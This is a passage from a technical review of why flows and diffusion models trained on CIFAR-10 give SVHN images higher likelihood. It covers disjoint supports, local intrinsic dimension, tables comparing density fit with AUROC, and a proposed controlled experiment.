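Zhang and colleagues think CIFAR-10 and SVHN come from distributions with disjoint supports, meaning that no region has probability under both. However many images one drew from the source of CIFAR-10, one would not expect a house number. On this view, a perfect model would give SVHN zero density, and the high density in actual models is an estimation error. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that the entropy identity leads to the same conclusion, because with disjoint supports and a perfect model, D(Q‖p_θ) is infinite and no difference in entropy can offset it.

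The error could be almost undetectable in training. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the true distribution gives equal probability to a million images, and there are 10,000 outliers. A model moves 1% of the probability to the outliers and spreads it evenly. Each outlier then has probability 10⁻⁶, higher than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ of each genuine image. But 99% of the model's samples are still genuine, and the average negative log-likelihood of the data rises by only about 0.01 nats, from 13.8155. With 100 outliers, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to rank them above the genuine images, and the rise is only 0.0001 nats.

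This explains how a diffusion model can produce excellent samples and score well on held-out photographs while wrongly ranking SVHN above CIFAR-10. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a model for giving too little density to a training image, but hardly at all for misplacing a tiny amount of probability elsewhere. Changing the training objective may therefore help more than improving the fit to CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues explicitly trained a PixelCNN++ to lower its density on outliers and found that likelihoods on the training distribution could stay high. This shows that the architecture can represent a model without the inversion, though this training needs examples of outliers.

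They also argue that overlapping supports would have implausible consequences, such as a wrong model detecting outliers better than the true one. To demonstrate this, they treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted new samples worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but separated them better from CelebA (AUROC 0.98 against 0.96). This is odd but not contradictory, because the best detector uses p/q, and a model that happens to be closer to p/q than to p will beat a perfect model of p.

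Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that whether the supports are disjoint cannot be tested, and a rough calculation shows why never seeing a house number from the source of CIFAR-10 would not settle the question. Suppose the source did produce house numbers, with total probability w and the same variety as SVHN. Glow needs about 10,641 bits for a CIFAR-10 test image, and a Glow trained on SVHN needs about 6,319 bits for an SVHN image. If these figures are close to the true entropies, a typical house number would have higher probability than a typical photograph for any w above 2⁻⁴³²², or about 10⁻¹³⁰¹. No dataset could distinguish a source with w barely above this threshold from one that never produces house numbers. In practice, one would never draw a house number from either source, but a perfect model would rank the datasets correctly only for the second.

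Kamkari and colleagues agree that the supports are probably disjoint but doubt that poor fit causes the inverted ranking. They cite the earlier finding that SVHN images almost always have higher likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model than the model's own samples. A flow is by definition a perfect model of its own samples, so the ranking can be inverted even when the model fits the in-distribution data perfectly. A diffusion model is only approximately a perfect model of its own samples, because the density it samples from can differ from the one used to compute likelihoods.

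The reply does not fully refute the misfit argument. It shows that a distribution can give higher density to images it never produces in practice, but that distribution is the model's, not CIFAR-10's. The model's density may be high around SVHN because training left an error there.

### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues use local intrinsic dimension to explain what such a region could look like. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is the number of directions in which one can move from it and stay where the model places its probability mass. A point on a circle drawn on a flat sheet has a local intrinsic dimension of 1, although the sheet has two dimensions. If simple images can vary in fewer directions than complex ones, they occupy a thinner region, where a small amount of probability produces a very high density.

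Their illustration is a mixture of two widely separated Gaussians in three dimensions. The in-distribution component has weight 1 − δ and standard deviations σ, σ and ε, so with a tiny ε it resembles a flat disc. The outlier component has weight δ and standard deviations ε, σ and ε, which makes it resemble a thin rod. A Gaussian's peak density is its weight divided by (2π)^(3/2) times the product of its standard deviations. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, this gives:

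| Component | Local intrinsic dimension | Share of samples | Peak density |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 2 | 0.999999 | 6.3 × 10⁷ |
| Outlier | 1 | 0.000001 | 6.3 × 10¹⁰ |

The outlier peak is δσ/ε = 1,000 times as dense, yet only one sample in a million comes from it. A training set of 50,000 points, the size of CIFAR-10's, would have about a 5% chance of containing one such sample. The density is also high around the peak, so a random in-distribution point would have a higher likelihood than a random outlier in fewer than one in 300 pairs, even though the model describes its own samples perfectly.

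The entropy identity gives the same number. The outlier component lacks one direction of width σ, which lowers its entropy by log(σ/ε) = 20.7 nats. Subtracting its divergence from the mixture, −log δ = 13.8 nats, leaves 6.9 nats, the logarithm of 1,000. Each further direction that the outliers lack would add 20.7 nats to their advantage in log-density. In an image with thousands of dimensions, outliers could therefore make up far less than one in a million samples and still have higher density.

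This also explains why the failure occurs only with simpler outliers, which can combine high density with negligible probability. If the outliers varied in more directions than the training data, a high density around them would add up to a large probability, and the model would generate them. The argument does not depend on how the model works, so Kamkari and colleagues expect it to hold for diffusion models as well as flows.

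To test this, Kamkari and colleagues estimated local intrinsic dimension from the trained diffusion model, adapting a method that Stanczuk and colleagues published in 2022. They make many copies of an image, add a little noise to each, and evaluate the score at each noisy copy. When the noise is this light, the score points back towards the thin region where the model's probability mass is concentrated, so the score vectors span only the directions that lead out of that region. Subtracting the number of these directions from 3,072 gives the estimate. On the circle, every score vector points along the radius, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1. Counting the directions requires a cutoff for what is effectively zero, which they set using only training images.

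Their detector accepts an image as in-distribution only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are above their thresholds. A high likelihood with a low dimension marks the image as an outlier. The AUROCs for likelihood alone and for both thresholds together were:

| Trained on | Outliers | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
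|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |

For the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, adding local intrinsic dimension raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.064 to 0.944. Unlike several complexity corrections, it did this without ruining detection when the model was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

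Part of this success comes from how Kamkari and colleagues compute the AUROC. With two thresholds, many pairs of settings give the same false-alarm rate, and they count the pair that catches the most outliers, which can't be found without the outliers. Setting either threshold low enough also removes its effect, so the result can never be worse than with likelihood alone. The 0.996 for the SVHN model was therefore certain in advance. A user who had to fix both thresholds without seeing any outliers might do worse.

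The result also doesn't show whether intrinsic dimension adds anything to ordinary image complexity. In the data of Serrà and colleagues, treating small PNG files as outliers, without any model, gave an AUROC of 0.923 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, close to the 0.944. The dimension estimates are also uncertain, since Kamkari and colleagues report that the estimator gives very different values from established methods on image datasets. They suggest that their detector works because it needs only the order of the values. Replacing local intrinsic dimension with PNG size, while keeping the same two-threshold rule and diffusion model, would show how much the geometric estimate contributes.

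Geometry explains how a model can give SVHN images high density without generating them, but not why the dense regions contain those images. For flows, Kamkari and colleagues point to a finding by Kirichenko's and Schirrmeister's groups that flows are sensitive to local pixel patterns, which SVHN and CIFAR-10 share. They suspect that diffusion models have the same sensitivity but consider the cause unresolved.

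## Whether a better density fit makes the ranking worse

Flows and diffusion models whose fit to CIFAR-10 differs by more than half a bit per dimension have AUROCs between 0.05 and 0.18 against SVHN, with no clear trend as the fit improves. In one Glow model, SVHN's lead in likelihood over CIFAR-10 stayed roughly constant throughout training. In some experiments on greyscale images and on image features, the ranking did get worse as the fit improved. None of these comparisons varies the fit of a diffusion model while holding everything else fixed.

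### What counts as better, and as worse

A model has a better density fit when it needs fewer bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. This is different from producing more convincing samples, or from using a more careful solver to compute the same model's likelihood, though people call those improvements "better" too.

A diffusion model can produce better samples while fitting the density worse. In *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps*, the wavelet cascade reached 2.35 bits per dimension and a Fréchet Inception Distance of 6.23. With an architecture and training weights designed for sample quality, the distance improved to 2.42, but the variational bound worsened to 10.31 bits per dimension, which is worse than the 8 bits of a uniform distribution over pixel values. Much of this worsening probably comes from the lightest noise levels,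 which get little weight in such training.

A more accurate solver changes the likelihood estimate but not the model's density. When Kamkari and colleagues used more solver steps with the diffusion model they tested, SVHN images still got higher likelihood estimates than CIFAR-10 images.

A "worse" ranking can also mean two things, a larger gap in average likelihood or a lower AUROC. In the earlier Gaussian example, the coefficients have variance 1 in the training data and ½ in the outliers. Suppose the model assumes a variance of c² for each coefficient. The outliers' lead in average log-density is then

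(1 − ½)/(2c²) nats per coefficient

Improving the fit from c² = 4 to the correct value, c² = 1, raises the average log-density of the training data by 0.318 nats and that of the outliers by 0.506, so the outliers' lead grows from 0.0625 nats to 0.25. The AUROC does not change, because both models rank images by their squared distance from the mean. The gap in bits per dimension can therefore widen without more pairs of images being ranked in the wrong order.

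### Fit and ranking across models

The table lists each model's fit and its SVHN result. Most of the fit values come from comparison tables compiled from earlier publications. ScoreFlow is the model that Song and colleagues trained with likelihood weighting, and DenseFlow is a normalizing flow from 2021. A dash marks a missing value.

| Model | Bits per dimension, CIFAR-10 test images | SVHN result |
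|---|---|---|
| Continuous flow, three resolutions | 3.60 or 3.79, depending on size | AUROC 0.05 |
| Continuous flow, two resolutions | 3.54 or 3.65, depending on size | AUROC 0.06 |
| Glow, smaller version | 3.46 | 2.39 bits per dimension |
| Continuous flow, one resolution | 3.38 | AUROC 0.07 |
| Glow, original | 3.35 | – |
| Score model with class labels | 3.11 | – |
| Score model of 2020 | 2.99 | AUROC 0.180, possibly for another checkpoint |
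| Flow matching, original paper | 2.99 | – |
| DenseFlow | 2.98 | – |
| Improved DDPM | 2.94 | AUROC 0.091, possibly for another checkpoint |
| ScoreFlow | 2.80 | – |
| Variational diffusion model | 2.49 | Two-sided AUROC 0.53 |
| Cascade, Laplacian pyramid (2025) | 2.36 | Two-sided AUROC 0.71 |
| Cascade, wavelets (2025) | 2.35 | Two-sided AUROC 0.74 |
| Neural spline flow of Kamkari and colleagues | – | AUROC 0.063 |
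| Diffusion model of Kamkari and colleagues | – | AUROC 0.064 |
| Flow matching of Bomatter and colleagues | – | AUROC 0.105 |

The wavelet cascade encodes CIFAR-10 in 1.11 fewer bits per dimension than the smaller Glow does, which is slightly more than SVHN's lead of 1.075 under that Glow. If SVHN's bits per dimension had stayed the same, CIFAR-10 would be slightly ahead on average under the cascade. The ranking therefore depends on how much of each improvement on CIFAR-10 carries over to SVHN.

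The AUROCs allow a rough estimate of how much SVHN's likelihood rose with the better density fit. Serrà and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.083 for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. If log-likelihoods are roughly Gaussian and equally spread under every model, Improved DDPM's AUROC of 0.091 corresponds to an SVHN lead over CIFAR-10 of about 1.04 bits per dimension. SVHN would then have gained about 0.48 bits per dimension over Glow, nearly as much as CIFAR-10's 0.52. The same calculation for the 2020 score model gives a lead of 0.71 and an SVHN gain of only 0.11, less than a quarter of CIFAR-10's 0.47.

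These two diffusion models fit CIFAR-10 almost equally well, so fit can't explain most of the difference between 0.091 and 0.180, unless the groups that scored SVHN used checkpoints that fit much worse.

Diffusion models do not always fit better than flows. DenseFlow, a flow, matches the 2020 score model to within 0.01 bits per dimension. Scoring SVHN images under both would compare the two types of model at nearly equal fit.

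The model with the better density fit also did better on blends of two photographs. The conditional Glow, with a fit of 3.53 bits per dimension, rated blends slightly above the originals, while the diffusion model of Zimmermann and colleagues, with a fit of 3.11, did not. The models also differ in architecture and training, so the improvement may not be due to fit.

### Comparisons within one study

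A single study usually prepares its images and computes its AUROCs in one way, which removes some of these differences. Kamkari and colleagues trained a flow and a diffusion model that had nearly identical AUROCs, which is good evidence that better samples need not improve the ranking. It is weaker evidence about fit, because sample quality does not determine likelihood. The two models were still trained differently. The flow trained for 400 epochs and the diffusion model for 200, and only the flow used a logit transform of the pixel values.

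*Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* gives AUROCs against SVHN of 0.07 for a continuous flow with one resolution, 0.06 for two and 0.05 for three. The multi-resolution models generate a coarse image first and then add the missing detail. They fit CIFAR-10 worse than the single-resolution model, so here a worse fit goes with a slightly worse ranking. However, the AUROC differences of 0.01 are no larger than the rounding, and the models differ in number of resolutions as well as in fit.

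Each multi-resolution model has a small and a large version. Enlarging the two-resolution model from 1.3 million to 3.3 million parameters improves the fit from 3.65 to 3.54 bits per dimension. The paper reports a single SVHN AUROC for this model without stating which version it is for, so the results don't show how model size affects the AUROC within one architecture.

The single-resolution flow has about 1.4 million parameters and the original Glow has 44 million, but their fits are nearly the same. The smaller flow's AUROC of 0.07 is also close to Glow's, so the inversion does not require a large number of parameters. The PixelCNN++ and Glow that Serrà and colleagues tested had the same AUROC. PixelCNN++'s published fit is 2.92 bits per dimension, which is 0.43 better than Glow's. If the tested models were close to the published ones, this improvement in fit did not change the AUROC.

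The cascades' two-sided AUROCs rise from 0.53 to 0.74 as the fit improves from 2.49 to 2.35, but the ranking could have become either much better or much worse. A two-sided test also does better when the inversion gets stronger, because SVHN's likelihoods move further from the centre. Under the earlier formula, a two-sided value of 0.53 corresponds to a one-sided AUROC of either 0.38 or 0.62, and 0.74 corresponds to either 0.15 or 0.85. Results for other diffusion models make the lower values more likely. The scores are also noisy, since the bound for each image used only 20 random samples, and the value for the standard model may come from a different set-up.

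Publishing the direction of the error for these three models would be especially useful, because they have the best fits in the table.

### Larger flows on greyscale images

The clearest sign that a better fit can harm the ranking comes from FashionMNIST and MNIST. In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal (2019) trained several flows built from fully connected layers. They compared a small masked autoregressive flow (MAF), with 1.1 million parameters, to a large one with 34.6 million. A MAF scales and shifts each pixel value by amounts that depend on the values before it. They also trained a block neural autoregressive flow (BNAF), which can transform each value more flexibly, and fitted a multivariate Gaussian.

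| Model trained on FashionMNIST | Average log-likelihood, FashionMNIST | Average log-likelihood, MNIST | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 294 | −31 | 0.865 |
| Small MAF | 613 | −517 | 0.918 |
| Large MAF | 1,749 | 1,267 | 0.735 |
| BNAF | 1,906 | 1,943 | 0.50 |

Moving from the small MAF to the large one raised the average log-likelihood by 1,136 nats for clothes but by 1,784 nats for digits, which were not in the training data. BNAF fitted the clothes best and gave digits a slightly higher average likelihood than clothes. Just and Ghosal computed the AUROC after fitting a logistic regression to the likelihoods. The regression can fit either direction, so their AUROC would not fall far below 0.5 even if the ranking were strongly inverted.

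A likely reason is that a more flexible flow can assign very high density to background pixels that are almost always black, and images of digits have even more of these pixels than images of clothes do.

Just and Ghosal then rotated the coordinates to match the data's principal components before training. A rotation preserves volume, so the log-likelihoods remain comparable. Two models fit the data worse after the rotation but ranked better. The large MAF's log-likelihood on clothes fell to 923 while its AUROC rose to 0.862, and BNAF's log-likelihood fell to 1,406 while its AUROC rose to 0.83. But the small MAF's fit and AUROC both fell, and AUROC hardly varied with fit among the three rotated models, so fit alone does not predict the ranking even in this study.

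Just and Ghosal report no inversion on CIFAR-10. Both of their MAFs had an AUROC of 1.0 against SVHN, although CIFAR-10's lead fell from 9,328 nats with the smaller model to 6,247 with the larger. These results are hard to reconcile with others, because Just and Ghosal's multivariate Gaussian also scored 1.0, while the one that Wang and colleagues fitted scored 0.02. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as the paper's histograms indicate, Just and Ghosal's Gaussian needs about 4.6 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and about 101 for SVHN, whereas an uncompressed image needs only 8.

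A mismatch in the order of the pixel values could produce this result. The standard CIFAR-10 files list all of an image's red values, then the green, then the blue, while SVHN arrays usually load with each pixel's three colour values together. Flattening both without reordering them would scramble the SVHN images, and a Gaussian or a fully connected flow would then assign them extremely low likelihood. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check. Even if the AUROCs are right, the two MAFs provide little evidence about models that fit as well as Glow, because they score about 6.0 and 4.8 bits per dimension.

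### Likelihood during training

Measuring likelihoods during training shows how the ranking changes as the fit improves, with the architecture and data held fixed. Nalisnick and colleagues did this for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and found that SVHN's lead stayed roughly constant. As the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images rose, the likelihood of SVHN images rose by a similar amount, although the model never trained on SVHN. Their variance formula predicts only which dataset has the higher likelihood, not the size of the gap, so it does not by itself explain why the gap stayed constant.

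Just and Ghosal's small MAF behaved differently on CIFAR-10. SVHN's likelihood rose early in training and then fell well below CIFAR-10's. They expected this pattern from any good density model, which would first learn what images have in common and then concentrate density around the training data. The later fall is weak evidence because of the possible error in their SVHN inputs. On the greyscale pair, BNAF's likelihood for digits fell this way only after they reduced the images to 100 principal components.

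*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) tracked a flow as it trained on image features instead of pixels. The loss fell on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN test data, so both became more likely under the flow. The AUROC peaked early and then dropped, so further training on CIFAR-10 made SVHN harder to detect. The researchers attribute much of the problem to overfitting and trained their final models for a single epoch. Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation, because the loss on unseen CIFAR-10 data was still falling. This is direct evidence that a better fit can worsen a ranking, though the ranking from features, unlike the one from pixels, is largely correct to begin with.

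All of these curves come from flows. A diffusion model may learn in a different order, because the weighting of its training loss determines how soon it learns fine detail and coarse layout. If it first improves on the smooth regions found in both datasets, SVHN's likelihood may rise more than CIFAR-10's. Later improvements that depend on the shapes of animals and vehicles would raise CIFAR-10's likelihood more.

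### Changing the ranking without improving the fit

No fixed relation between fit and ranking can hold for every model. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can learn to give a chosen outlier dataset low likelihood when its training includes those outliers, and the PixelCNN++ of Zhang and colleagues can do the same. Two models can therefore fit CIFAR-10 about equally well while one gives SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 and the other gives it lower.

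*Sliced-Wasserstein normalizing flows* (2022) reversed the ranking without training on outliers. The researchers trained Glow-based flows on CIFAR-10, first by maximum likelihood alone and then with an added sliced-Wasserstein term, which measures the distance between two distributions by projecting them onto many lines and comparing the projections. The first model gave 1,000 SVHN images higher likelihood than 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, as flows usually do. With the added term, the SVHN images got lower likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images, and the model's samples had a better inception score.

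The added term competes with likelihood during training, so a better fit probably doesn't explain the improvement. The training objective affects how a model behaves on images unlike its training data, which bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 don't measure. Glow and a diffusion model have different objectives, so it is risky to attribute a difference between them to fit.

### An experiment that would isolate fit

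Several things besides fit change between the rows of the table. ScoreFlow, for example, weights its training loss differently from the 2020 score model, and part of its advantage may also come from variational dequantization. The variational diffusion model's value is a bound rather than a probability-flow estimate. The dequantization method and the use of a bound can each shift the result by about 0.1 bits per dimension.

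Models also differ in whether they use data augmentation, which enlarges the training set with altered copies of its images. A Sparse Transformer, an autoregressive model, improved from 2.80 to 2.53 bits per dimension with augmentation, but the augmented model also had 152 million parameters instead of 59 million. Augmentation could also affect SVHN likelihoods independently of how well the model fits CIFAR-10, for instance by exposing the model to rotated or recoloured images.

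A controlled test would use one U-Net design at four or five widths, with the same noise process, loss weights, CIFAR-10 images and augmentation. Researchers would train each width with several random seeds, save checkpoints during training, and score SVHN and unseen CIFAR-10 images at every checkpoint with the same solver and tolerance. Reusing the same dequantization noise and trace-estimation vectors for each image would make small changes between checkpoints easier to detect.

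Plotting SVHN's bits per dimension against CIFAR-10's would show how much SVHN improves for a given improvement on CIFAR-10. As the fit improves, SVHN's lead would stay constant if the slope is 1, widen if it is above 1, and narrow if it is below 1. For example, if CIFAR-10 improved from 3.2 to 2.9 bits per dimension while SVHN improved from 2.1 to 1.7, the slope would be 1.33 and the lead would grow from 1.1 to 1.2. Researchers would also need to report the AUROC, since the Gaussian example shows that the gap can widen without changing the order of any pair.

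Comparing results across checkpoints with results across network widths would also separate the effect of longer training from that of greater capacity. A large network trained for a long time may begin to memorize its training images. Its fit to unseen CIFAR-10 images would then stop improving, while the density it assigns to other images would keep changing.

The computation is manageable. With 2,000 images from each dataset, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.1 is about 0.005. Each image takes roughly 550 network evaluations, so one checkpoint would take about 2.2 million evaluations for each draw of the noise and trace vectors.
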